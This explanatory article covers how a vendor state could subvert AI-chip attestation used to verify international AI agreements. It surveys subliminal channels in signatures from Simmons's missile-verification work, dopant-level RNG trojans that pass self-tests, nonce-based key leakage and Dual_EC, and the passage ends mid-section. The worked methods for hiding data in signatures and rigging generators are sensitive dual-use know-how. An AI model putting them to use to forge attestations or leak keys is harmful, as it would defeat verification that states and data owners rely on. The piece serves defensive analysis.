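# Backdoored random numbers, subverted keys and leaked signing keys in attestation chips

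## What does an attestation chip do?

An attestation chip is a chip, or an isolated block inside a larger chip, that signs statements about the machine it sits in. These statements, called attestations, describe the machine's hardware, the firmware it has loaded (the low-level software that starts and controls the machine) and, in some designs, the workload it is running. They are for people who cannot inspect the machine themselves and have no particular reason to trust its owner. For example, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a bank whose systems might refuse to transact with a computer that cannot show it is in a good state. Makers of AI chips offer attestation to customers who want to process private data on rented machines.

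AI governance researchers have proposed a higher-stakes use for these chips, which is letting rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party that tries to show it is complying the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. Few facilities can make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. A state that can direct or coerce a chip's designer or manufacturer (a "vendor state") might secretly make the chip generate random numbers that the state's agencies can predict, use keys that they can work out, or produce ordinary-looking signatures that gradually leak the signing key. The chip would still start,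 run and sign. Whether anyone would notice the tampering, and whether a protocol could make it harmless, depends on the details of how attestation works.

### Signatures, random numbers and nonces

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer shares. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for federal agencies, sets out the procedure. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the message and signature belong together. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes, but the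 check cannot show whether that holder is the chip. The standard also warns that conforming to it does not make a particular implementation secure.

Private keys have to be unpredictable, and a chip gets unpredictable numbers from a random number generator, or RNG. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) describes a generator as an entropy source combined with a deterministic algorithm. The entropy source is typically physical, such as electrical noise in a circuit. The algorithm stretches a short noisy input into as many random-looking bits as the chip needs. It always turns the same input into the same output, so all the unpredictability has to come from the noise.

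Entropy measures that unpredictability in bits. A value with n bits of entropy is one of about 2^n equally likely possibilities, so a fair coin toss has one bit. A 256-bit key with 256 bits of entropy has too many possibilities for any search to find it. If the generator instead stretched only 32 bits of entropy into a key of the same length, there would be about 4.3 billion possible keys, and someone who knew the stretching algorithm could try them all on an ordinary computer in a day. On its own, the weaker key would still look as random as the stronger one.

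A nonce is a number used once, and the term has two uses here. In attestation, the Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number with its request so that nobody can answer with an old report. This nonce is public, and "challenge" is a clearer name for it. Many signature schemes also need a separate nonce, which must stay secret. In ECDSA, the elliptic curve scheme in the NIST standard, the signer uses a new secret number for every message. The signature then amounts to one equation with two unknowns, the private key and the nonce, so anyone who learns the nonce behind a single signature can solve for the private key and use it to sign anything.

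### From key to checked report

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, is a convenient example. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full specification of the chip's security system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs it from public documents, driver code and experiments.

Attestation begins with a device identity key. Each H100 has its own, fused into the hardware. In general, a chip can generate such a key internally with its RNG, or the factory can generate it and copy it in, which gives the factory a chance to keep a copy.

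Next, somebody has to register the public half of the key pair, or a distant Verifier could not tell a genuine chip's key from a forger's. The manufacturer does this by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a real chip of this model. The H100 has a chain of five certificates, each vouched for by the one above, ending in a root certificate that NVIDIA signs itself. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the public key, although not secret, needs guarding on its way to registration, because an attacker who can swap in a different public key gets the manufacturer's endorsement for a key that the attacker controls. That route can be long, and Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a blockchain research group, notes that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

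When the machine starts, the chip measures its firmware by hashing it. Code in read-only memory computes the digest of the next piece of software before handing control to it, and each piece then does the same for the one after it. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs reports. The chip signs a certificate for the attestation key with its device identity key.

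*EnclaveX* (2026) describes an exchange in which the Verifier sends a challenge and the GPU signs a report containing that challenge and the measurements. Because the challenge was unpredictable, the signature must be newer than the request, but the chip could have taken the measurements long before it signed them.

Finally, the Verifier checks what it has received. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces this to three tests: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurements match a reference that the Verifier trusts, and the challenge is the fresh one. An H100 report has 64 measurement records, which the Verifier's software compares with a list of permitted values. The software also checks with an online service whether the certificates have been revoked. NVIDIA runs that service and supplies the permitted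 values. The software uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, which stops a tampered driver from substituting a false one, but the root is still NVIDIA's. This dependence on the manufacturer is tolerable for a bank, but it is the main difficulty between rival states.

Suppose states have agreed to declare all large AI training runs, and the chips in a Prover's data centre issue a report, in the form of a certificate, for each job.

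| Field | Content | Use to the Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Public key ending 7c41, with the maker's certificate | Ties the report to one genuine chip |
| Firmware | Digest 9f2e…b0 | Must match the approved version |
| Workload | Training; code digest 51aa…3d, data digest c803…17 | Must match what the Prover declared |
| Time used | 720 chip-hours | Must add up, with other reports, to the chip's total |
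| Certificate number | 58 | A gap in the numbering reveals a missing report |
| Challenge | 4d17…e2 | Must equal the number the Verifier just sent |
| Signature | Two long numbers computed from all of the above | Must pass the check with the chip's public key |

The running number and the chip-hours follow two options that Baker and colleagues outline for catching a Prover who quietly deletes certificates. If a Prover without the private key changes the 720 to 72, the signature no longer matches and the Verifier sees it at once. A Prover who has the key can compute a new signature for the altered report, which then passes every cryptographic check. Only an outside source, such as a separate record of how long the chip ran, could then show that something was wrong.

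### What AI agreements would ask of the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations by itself. The first is security features built into AI chips, and the others rely on external devices or on people. The on-chip layer is attractive because firmware on the chip can examine the code and data directly, while an outside sensor has to infer what the chip is computing from its power draw or network traffic.

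The layer requires secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. The version they find most promising also includes a private key that the Prover cannot read or overwrite without leaving traces. Signed workload certificates could then help a Verifier establish three of the four things it needs to know: that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the properties the rules require, and that known data centres are doing no large undeclared work. Chips that cannot run without a current licence might help with the fourth, ruling out hidden data centres.

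Baker and colleagues count untrusted supply chains among the severe, unsolved problems of the on-chip layer. In Appendix A.1 they consider the case where the Verifier distrusts the chip's designer as well as the factory, which hardware security research often leaves out. Two of the difficulties they name there are generating keys securely and the designer's customary power to sign firmware updates. For the second, they suggest revocation, the standard procedure for withdrawing a key. Revocation offers limited help with key generation, because a Verifier revokes a key after learning that someone has stolen it, and a good backdoor leaves no sign of the theft. Even if the Verifier found out, a chip with a rigged generator would produce a replacement key with the same flaw.

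One of Scher and Thiergart's aims is to track where AI chips are. In one method, a chip answers timed signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. They call protection of the chip's private signing key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could have a different machine answer in the chip's name. They note that the H100 has such a key but find it unclear how well NVIDIA has protected it. They assume the adversaries are the most capable states, and they think existing chips are probably insecure against them.

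They also consider mounting a separate secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could be simpler and therefore easier to secure, and it could be added to existing chips. But they warn that here too another party might have backdoored the processor or the enclosure to allow extraction of the private key. A separate device helps by narrowing the part that needs scrutiny, but its users still have to trust whoever supplies it.

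Most of this hardware does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the ones treaty verification needs most are the least mature, including on-chip metering of computation and enforcement built into the hardware. One design in that survey would spread some 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block would check signed licences and draw its nonces from a physical noise source, so random numbers matter to enforcement as well as to reporting. Designers of future chips can still choose key generation and signing protocols with a hostile vendor in mind, but most of those choices are already fixed in the hardware of chips now in data centres.

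### Payloads and what they are after

A vendor state's aims for a backdoor would depend on its other role in the agreement. If it is also the Prover, it has a motive to forge reports about its own data centres. If it is the Verifier, its chips sit in a rival's data centres, and it may prefer to read the data that passes through them. The vendor could also be a third state that sells to both sides.

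A deliberate malicious change to a chip's design or fabrication is usually called a hardware trojan. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on detecting them, divides a trojan into a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives a simple example in which the trigger fires on a rare combination of input signals, perhaps one in 2^n for n inputs, and the payload is a switch that routes secret data to an output where the attacker can read it. A detector can look for the unusually selective condition and for the path from the secret data to the output.

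A cryptographic payload can work without a trigger or a channel for leaking secrets. For example, a random number generator that supplies 32 bits of entropy instead of the specified 256 doesn't transmit any secret. It may not need a trigger either, because it can run from the first day without causing a visible fault. How a trigger works and how someone inserts a change into a design are separate problems from what the payload does to the keys.

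Such a payload could target three kinds of secret: the long-term key that gives a chip its identity, the attestation key, and the nonce used in each signature. The identity key is the most valuable. On the H100 this is the device identity key, and whoever has it can certify an attestation key of their own making, so deriving a fresh attestation key from the firmware measurements doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the identity key. The nonce is worth stealing because, in schemes like ECDSA, anyone who knows it can compute the key that made the signature.

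Session keys protect data rather than identity. When an H100 begins confidential work, the GPU and its host processor agree on a master secret and derive 44 separate keys from it, which protect commands and data in transit between them. This kind of key agreement normally needs a secret random number from each side, and an eavesdropper who can predict either number can compute the shared secret. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers the generation after the H100, lists the protected data as model weights, prompts, generated text and the intermediate values of the computation.

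A vendor state that has a chip's signing key can forge reports and deceive the Verifier. It can also read data if it has the session keys, which harms the Prover. A forged report can lead to exposed data too, because on these systems the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation passes, and users rely on that result when they send their secrets. As Flashbots describe it, users believe that they are encrypting their data for a program on secure hardware, while the adversary holds the decryption key.

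## Has treaty verification met hidden channels before?

Yes. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found that the proposed sensors could send true, properly authenticated reports that also gave away the missiles' locations. He called the hidden path a subliminal channel. It carries a message in the free choices a device makes when producing a valid signature, so checking the signature does not reveal it. A state that installs a rival's attestation chips in its data centres has much the same problem as the Americans would have had with Soviet sensors in their silos.

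### The missile shell game

American planners feared that their missile silos would soon be unable to survive a first strike. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a public summary of ways to protect land-based missiles, warned that the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at every silo and still have thousands left. One answer was to build more silos than missiles and hide which ones were occupied. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how giant trucks would move 100 Minuteman missiles at random around 1,000 silos, with observers unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. At two warheads per silo, an attacker would need 2,000 warheads to be sure of hitting all 100 missiles, but only 200 with a list of the occupied silos.

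A force hidden like this is hard to count. The proposal was to put a Soviet sensor package in every silo. It would detect whether a missile was there, sign the one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. Klaus Schmeh, who retold the story on ScienceBlogs in 2018, adds that each unit would have a sealed case and a self-destruct mechanism, and that only the Americans would know which serial number belonged to which silo. The Soviets could query all 1,000 units, and more than 100 reports of a missile would mean that the Americans had cheated.

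A sensor that could hide ten extra bits in its reports would ruin the arrangement. Ten bits can encode 1,024 different numbers, enough to reveal to Moscow which of the 1,000 silos the sensor was in. The trucks would eventually make that information out of date, but the next round of reports would update it, so the 900 empty silos would no longer protect the missiles.

### Readable by one side, unforgeable for the other

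The problem had first come up with seismic sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, calls the monitored country the host and the monitoring country the receiver; in an AI agreement they would be the Prover and the Verifier. The host must be able to read each message to check that it contains only what the two sides agreed. The receiver must know that the host has not forged or altered it. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, treats it as a condition for Soviet acceptance of the missile plan that the USSR could verify the signatures and the United States could not forge them.

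Ordinary encryption with a single key can't let the host read each message before it leaves and also prevent the host from forging messages. Suppose the device adds 16 zero bits to the end of each message and encrypts the whole. The receiver decrypts it and accepts it if the zeros are there. A forger who sends a random ciphertext has a one in 65,536 chance of passing this check. But the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that held the key could forge reports. The host would have to let each message out unread and wait for the key. A two-key system removes the wait. The device keeps the encryption key secret and the host gets the matching decryption key in advance, so the host can read every message but can't forge one. Digital signatures use private and public keys in the same way.

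According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the test-ban designers used the two-key system RSA for about 100 million bits of seismic data a day. A government could disown an embarrassing message by saying that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it, so the sensor had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed the package. Each side still suspected the other's equipment of having hidden functions.

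### How a choice carries information

Simmons saw that the host can confirm that a ciphertext decrypts to the expected message, but that this does not rule out other ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message.

In a toy example, the report "missile present" has four valid authenticators (check values that show a message is genuine), A, B, C and D. Whichever one the sensor sends passes the host's test. But the sensor's designers have agreed with Moscow that A means the northern quarter of the field, B the eastern, C the southern and D the western. In general, the choice among N valid authenticators for the same message carries log2 N bits.

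| Valid authenticators for one message | Hidden bits | What Moscow could learn about a full silo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 | Which half of the field it is in |
| 4 | 2 | Which quarter |
| 32 | 5 | Which group of about 31 silos |
| 1,024 | 10 | Exactly which silo |

In Simmons's one-bit version, the device has two secret encryption keys, but the host believes it has only one. The host's decryption key works on the output of either. The device encrypts the report with one key to send a 0 and with the other to send a 1. The receiver decrypts the report, encrypts it again with each key and checks which result matches the encrypted report it received.

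In the missile plan, the choice of cipher left room for a hidden channel. *Information Hiding*, an annotated bibliography with a summary of Simmons's history, describes sensors that would encrypt each report twice, first with a Soviet algorithm and then with an American one. If the Soviets chose Rabin's cipher, which allows two ciphertexts for the same message, each report could carry a hidden bit. A sensor would then need ten reports to send its number, and the Soviets would have to know that all ten came from the same sensor.

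Hiding bits this way weakens the authentication. In the example with 16 zeros, a random forgery succeeds once in 65,536 tries if each message has one valid ciphertext. With two valid ciphertexts per message, it succeeds once in 32,768 tries, and with 1,024 it succeeds once in 64. Simmons's general rule is that hiding l bits reduces r bits of authentication to r − l. He also had no practical cipher with many ciphertexts per message, and the first channels carried only a couple of bits.

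### From prisoners to digital signatures

The work on treaty verification was classified, so Simmons presented the problem in 1983 as a story about prisoners. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this as long as he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message. The prisoners therefore insist on authenticating their messages, and they hide their escape plan in the authentication. The warden represents the American host, and the prisoners represent the sensor and its makers in Moscow. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the story a ruse to get academics to work on the treaty problem.

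Soon afterwards, two new signature schemes appeared that suited subliminal channels far better than anything Simmons had used before. In both, the signer picks a new secret nonce, r, for each signature, and a great many values of r are valid.

Ong, Schnorr and Shamir designed one of them. The signer has a secret number u and publishes a large number n that is too hard to factor, along with a public key k = −1/u². To sign a message m, the signer computes two numbers, with all arithmetic modulo n:

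s1 = ½(m/r + r)

s2 = ½u(m/r − r)

Anyone can check that s1² + k·s2² equals m. The nonce r cancels out of this sum, so the check gives the same result whatever r was. A signer can therefore use a hidden message as r, and a receiver who knows u can recover it as s1 − s2/u. J. M. Pollard broke the signature scheme in the week after Simmons presented the paper. This removed what Simmons considered the most attractive way to build the channel, but the idea behind it was still sound.

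ElGamal's scheme survived, and small numbers are enough to show the channel in it. Let the public prime be 23 and the public base 5. The secret key u is 7, so the public key is 5^7 modulo 23, which is 17. The signer wants to sign the message 10 and hide the number 9, and so uses 9 as the nonce:

- The first half of the signature is x = 5^9 modulo 23, which is 11.
- The second half, y, has to satisfy 10 = 7·11 + 9y modulo 22, which gives y = 17.
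- A checker computes 17^11 · 11^17 and 5^10. Both equal 9 modulo 23, so the signature is valid.
- A receiver who knows the secret key computes (10 − 7·11)/17 modulo 22 and gets 9, the hidden number.

With a prime this small, only ten numbers can serve as the nonce, so the choice carries log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. At realistic sizes the capacity is much larger. In both schemes the signature is about twice as long as the message, and Simmons calculated that only half of it contributes to authentication. The other half can carry a hidden message as long as the open one without making forgery any easier. By 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits per signature, enough to give a silo's number twenty times in one report.

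The receiver needs the signing key to read this channel, which is a drawback for its users. Simmons returned to the shortcomings of his ElGamal channel in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994). Two prisoners who share the key must each trust the other not to forge messages. In the shell game, if Moscow had held the sensors' keys, it could also have invented reports of extra missiles and accused the Americans of cheating. As with ECDSA, someone who knows the nonce can also use the equation to find the key, so a chip can leak its own signing key this way.

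A narrower channel works without a shared key. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes it for the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a relative of ElGamal's scheme and the forerunner of the ECDSA signatures that many chips use today. Two accomplices agree that certain bits of the signature, for example bits 72 to 81, will hold the message. The signer then tries different nonces until those ten bits match the message, which takes about a thousand attempts on average.

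Simmons had asked whether a high-capacity channel could work without the signer giving up the key. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues (1996) showed that ElGamal's scheme has one. The paper also argues that the design of the DSA leaves as little room as possible for hidden messages, contrary to the popular belief that it leaves as much as possible, although trying different nonces still works.

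### How solid is the story?

According to Schmeh's account on ScienceBlogs, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had worked on the missile protocol with the contractor TRW, thought that Simmons's method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. This account of the NSA's view is second-hand but technically plausible. If each message has exactly one valid authenticator, the choice of authenticator carries log2 1 = 0 bits. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends this remedy, using a signature scheme such as RSA that needs no random number. One of Schmeh's readers, who had looked through Simmons's chapter, suggested that the mistake was to let the Soviets choose their own algorithm in the hope of learning something about their cryptography. If so, the Americans could have closed the channel by not giving the Soviets that choice. But Schmeh also writes that all the experts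 had approved the protocol before it reached Simmons, so they had apparently not noticed that it needed a fix.

The treaty setting is less certain. In Schmeh's retelling, the plan served SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet arms limitation agreement, which supposedly limited the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. Another reader objected that SALT II required no such cut, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the newer MX. The objection seems right, because the US Department of Defense still counted about 1,000 land-based missiles in December 1980, and the plan Congress approved, with 4,600 shelters, was for the MX. SALT II also relied on remote monitoring. *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in 1979, discusses "national technical means" of surveillance, such as satellites.

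The plan itself could still have been real. The Defense Department's list of thirty basing concepts includes moving Minuteman missiles among multiple shelters, but it omits the verification details because they were classified. In the abstract of his history, Simmons claims only that the United States was considering such a protocol in 1978, without mentioning SALT II or a limit of 100. Most likely, the study was real and the treaty details were misremembered or changed in retelling.

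Simmons's history is hard to confirm independently. He wrote it almost twenty years after the event and based its illustrations on notes he could no longer follow. Schmeh could not reconstruct the original attack from it. The accounts in *Nuclear Command and Control* and *Information Hiding* both draw on Simmons, so they don't confirm it independently. The signature channels are much better established, because anyone can check the algebra.

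The shell game never went into use, and Simmons blamed its cost, not the hidden channel. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty relied instead on sampling, in which the Soviets could name 20 silos and the Americans would take off the covers so that Soviet satellites could see inside.

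## How can weakened random numbers still look random?

Simmons's channels need a device that chooses its random numbers to suit a hidden message. A vendor state could instead build a chip that chooses its numbers at random from a set so small that the state can guess the chip's secrets. Outsiders have trouble noticing because many hardware generators encrypt their output as the last step, and encryption makes almost any input look random.

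### From noise to output

Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which came out in 2012, contain one of the best documented hardware generators. Hamburg, Kocher and Marson (2012), in *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator*, reviewed the design for Intel. Software requests numbers from it with an instruction called RDRAND. Each number is the product of four stages:

- The noise source is a small circuit that balances between 0 and 1 until heat in the silicon tips it one way. It produces about three billion bits a second.
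- The health test counts six short patterns in each block of 256 bits. A healthy block has between 110 and 164 ones, for example. The test is there to catch a circuit that is stuck or repeating itself, and about 1% of perfectly random blocks fail it by chance.
- The conditioner condenses many noisy bits into fewer, more evenly random ones. It uses AES, a standard cipher, with a fixed key that is not secret.
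- The output generator stores a 128-bit key K and a 128-bit counter c, which the conditioner keeps refreshing. For each output, r, it adds one to the counter and encrypts the result: r = AES_K(c).

The raw noise is imperfect. In data Intel supplied from pre-production chips, the shares of ones and zeros typically differed by 12 percentage points, and by almost 25 in one chip. The later stages have plenty of margin to correct this. At start-up, the generator collects at least 33,024 healthy bits to make one 128-bit key, so 0.004 bits of entropy in each would be enough.

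Hamburg and colleagues warn that the same processing makes defects in the noise source harder to observe, and production chips give users no access to the raw noise. Suppose the source failed completely, and the output generator went on encrypting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key that never changed. In a good cipher, changing one input bit changes about half the output bits, so the results would show no bias or pattern. Anyone with the key could predict the whole sequence, but nobody else could distinguish it from real randomness by any practical test.

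### Fixing the state bits

In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), the extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues worked out how a chip factory could exploit this. They placed their trojan in the output generator. The noise source and the health test come earlier in the chain, so they keep working normally.

The trojan permanently fixes the cells that store all 128 bits of K and 128 − n bits of c, each at 0 or 1. The attacker chooses n when designing the trojan. The other n bits of c still vary at random. The output is still AES_K(c), but it can now take only 2^n values, and someone who knows the fixed bits can compute them all.

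With n = 32, one ordinary processor running 100 million encryptions a second can list all 4.3 billion possible outputs in 43 seconds. The attacker must then recognise the right one. If the chip used the output as a signature nonce, the attacker can derive a candidate private key from each candidate nonce, and only the true key matches the chip's public key.

A 256-bit nonce needs two outputs. Under light load the Ivy Bridge generator refreshes its state before each output, which would give 2^64 combinations. But if the chip simply joins the two halves, the attacker doesn't have to try every pair. Using elliptic curve arithmetic, the attacker can build a table of what each possible first half contributes, then search for a second half that fits. This takes about 2^33 steps, twice the work of a single 32-bit search.

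The physical change is very small. Factories make transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. Becker and colleagues change the type of dopant in four of the 32 transistors in each affected cell. With n = 32, the trojan alters 896 transistors across 224 stuck cells. It adds no components and doesn't change the wiring, so comparing photographs of the chip with its design is unlikely to reveal it.

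The weakened generator must also pass the chip's self-test. At each power-up, the chip replaces the noise with a known sequence, produces four outputs and condenses their 512 bits into a 32-bit checksum, which must match a value built into the hardware. Stuck bits change the outputs, but the attacker knows the test sequence and can simulate different stuck values until the checksum matches. Each attempt has a one in 2^32 chance of matching, so a few billion are usually enough. The 224 stuck bits have 2^224 possible settings, and about 2^192 of those should pass.

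Becker and colleagues also considered disabling the self-test's error signal, but a test that never found a manufacturing defect might arouse suspicion. If the attacker instead chooses values that produce the expected checksum, the test still catches ordinary defects. A 128-bit checksum would make the search for such values infeasible, although a factory that controls the whole chip could change the stored reference value instead.

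Intel relies on this self-test because it left out the usual connections for reading a circuit's internal state, since they could also help an attacker. Intel (2025) still gives that reason in its guide for programmers. In a comment on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), Nicholas Weaver pointed out that a connection that let testers read the whole output would have exposed the stuck bits.

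Becker and colleagues then ran the output for n = 32 through NIST's suite of statistical tests for random number generators, and it passed them all. The tests detect uneven counts and various patterns, which AES removes. A sample of 100 million bits would contain 781,250 outputs, including about 70 identical pairs, but none of the tests checks for repeats of whole outputs.

The study is limited as evidence about real chips because Becker and colleagues do not report making one. They modified cell layouts from an open library and designed the generator themselves from published descriptions of Intel's. They argue that the dopant change is practical because a commercial technique for protecting circuits from copying already does something very similar. In their conference slides, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) suggest that the main obstacle would be learning the design and the test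 procedure. That would hinder a rogue factory, but a vendor state that can direct the chip's designer can get both.

Nobody has shown that Intel's own generator contains such a change. Schneier wrote that the NSA could persuade Intel to make one, but that he had no idea whether it had. In *Random number generation influenced, HW RNG*, Johnston (2013) took the accusation as aimed at himself and denied colluding with the NSA to produce a subverted design.

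Becker and colleagues used the same method in a second trojan. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power use depended on the secret data, but its outputs stayed correct. In simulation, someone who knew what to look for could recover the key from the power measurements. The standard power-analysis attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before the change.

### Counting repeats

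An outsider who doesn't know the stuck bits can't predict the outputs, but may notice them repeating because so few are possible. If 2^n outputs are equally likely, the chance that k draws are all different is roughly e^(−k²/2^(n+1)), which falls to one half when k is about 1.18 × 2^(n/2). By the same arithmetic, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

Intel gives 800 megabytes a second as the most its generator can deliver. At that rate, a tester with direct access to a chip would need the following times:

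| Free bits, n | Values the attacker must try | Outputs for an even chance of a repeat | Time to draw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 77,000 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 billion | 100 seconds |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 trillion | 7 hours |
| 128 (no trojan) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 14,000 years |

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's search but adds only about 40% to the tester's. Even for n = 64, the outputs take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A repeat would be strong evidence of a weakened generator, because a sound one would practically never produce a repeat. RDRAND returns at most 64 bits at a time, but the tester has to compare complete 128-bit outputs, because even a sound generator will probably repeat a 64-bit value within about 5 billion draws.

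The test becomes much weaker when each chip reveals only a few random numbers. The tester then has to pool outputs from many chips, which works only if the chips have the same stuck bits. Chips in Becker and colleagues' design would, because the factory's masks (the stencils that set the pattern of every chip) determine which bits are stuck. Another payload might derive a different set from each chip's serial number. If 10,000 chips with n = 32 reveal 100 outputs each and all have the same stuck bits, the pooled million outputs should contain about 116 repeats. If the stuck bits differ from chip to chip, a repeat can be expected only within a single chip's 100 outputs, and the chance of finding even one across all 10,000 chips is about 1%.

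Attestation chips are hard to test because they may never output their random numbers directly. With ECDSA, a tester can still look for repeated nonces, since two signatures made with the same key and nonce have the same first half. But each signature provides only one nonce to compare. If the nonce combines two independently refreshed 32-bit outputs, the tester needs about 5 billion signatures for an even chance of seeing a repeat, far more than a chip that signs a few reports a day will ever produce. The attacker's shortcut still needs only about 2^33 steps.

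Some predictable generators never repeat a value. An encrypted counter produces a new value every time, but a vendor who knows the key and the starting point can predict each one. Another of Schneier's commenters suggested that a weakness might be active only in chips sold to a particular country or customer, in which case a tester who bought samples elsewhere would not find it.

### Faults that nobody planned

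Accidents show how long a weak generator can go unnoticed. Hamburg and colleagues describe a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL on Debian and Ubuntu Linux that compromised every key the library generated on those systems from September 2006 to May 2008. Almost the only unpredictable input left was the number that the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values. The fault lasted 20 months, even though someone comparing a few hundred keys of the same type and size could have expected to find a repeat.

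In October 2025, *x86/amd* (Price, 2025), a proposed change to the Linux kernel, reported a fault in RDSEED, an instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors that supplies starting values for other random number generators. When Price loaded the machine's memory heavily, more than 10% of the results that RDSEED marked as successful were zero. A properly random 32-bit value is zero about once in 4.3 billion draws. AMD confirmed the fault in *RDSEED Failure on AMD "Zen 5" Processors* (2025), rated it as high severity and began releasing fixes that month. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

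The consequences depended on how software used the numbers. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains the Linux random number generator, calculated that Linux would draw 768 bits from RDSEED at start-up even if it had no other source. Losing a tenth would leave 688 bits, well above the 256 it needs. A program that built a 128-bit seed from four 32-bit values would have had much less margin. If each value had an independent 10% chance of being zero, one seed in 10,000 would be all zeros.

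Price could see the zeros because RDSEED delivered them straight to his program. Donenfeld worried about RDRAND, which takes its seeds from the same source but encrypts before delivering its output. If part of its key were zeros, he wrote, "we probably wouldn't notice". Borislav Petkov, replying for AMD in the discussion of Price's revised patch, said that as far as he knew RDRAND was unaffected. Donenfeld accepted this, but he had no easy way to check it from the output. A Verifier that doubted a rival's chip would have the same difficulty and much less reason to trust the manufacturer's word.

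Cruder faults are easier to catch. Xen Project developers (2025) proposed disabling RDSEED on another AMD chip, where it always returned the same value. *x86/CPU/AMD* (Safonov, 2026) describes an embedded AMD processor whose RDRAND produced only zeros. Linux detected this at boot and printed a warning but did not hide the instruction from other programs, and some still tried to use it.

Nothing suggests that any of these faults was deliberate, but a vendor could imitate one and call it a mistake if someone found it. That excuse would be less convincing for Becker and colleagues' trojan. An accidental defect that held the same 224 bits constant would have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the right self-test checksum, so a chip that passed with those bits stuck would be strong evidence of intent.

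### Anyone who learns the fixed bits can use them

The stuck bits work like a password that the vendor can never change. Bernstein (2013), in *Trojan hardware RDRAND*, notes that they make the output predictable to anyone who knows the chip builder's secret. An employee could sell that secret, a spy could steal it, or a laboratory could read it from the silicon. One leak would expose every chip made from the same masks. If the vendor state used the same model in its own data centres, it would be exposed too, and a rival that had found the secret might exploit it quietly rather than complain.

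With n = 32, a rival that can read a chip's outputs doesn't need the secret, because about 95 billion draws should turn up nearly all of the 4.3 billion possible values. At Intel's top rate this takes about half an hour, and the list fills 69 gigabytes. The rival can then search the list just as the vendor would, and can use it against any chip with the same stuck bits. With n = 64 this approach is impractical because the list would fill about 295 exabytes (295 billion gigabytes), but the vendor's own search also becomes about four billion times longer. A vendor that wants to keep the access to itself without a longer search needs a backdoor based on public-key cryptography, in which the chip holds only a public key and only the vendor has the matching private key.

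## How does the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor work?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random number generator with a public-key backdoor of this kind. The NSA supplied the design, and NIST made it a federal standard in 2006. Its specification includes two constants, P and Q. Whoever chose them could have kept a secret number, d, that links them. Anyone who has d can use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict what comes next. Reading the specification, including P and Q, is not enough to make these predictions.

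The Dual EC backdoor works even when the generator starts from a perfectly random 256-bit seed, whereas a generator with stuck bits is weak because it lacks entropy. Dual EC has about 2^240 possible outputs, so a tester who looks for repeats won't find any.

### Points on a curve

P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Dual EC normally uses a standard curve called P-256, on which x and y are 256-bit numbers. A fixed rule for "adding" two points gives another point on the curve, and sQ is the sum of s copies of Q.

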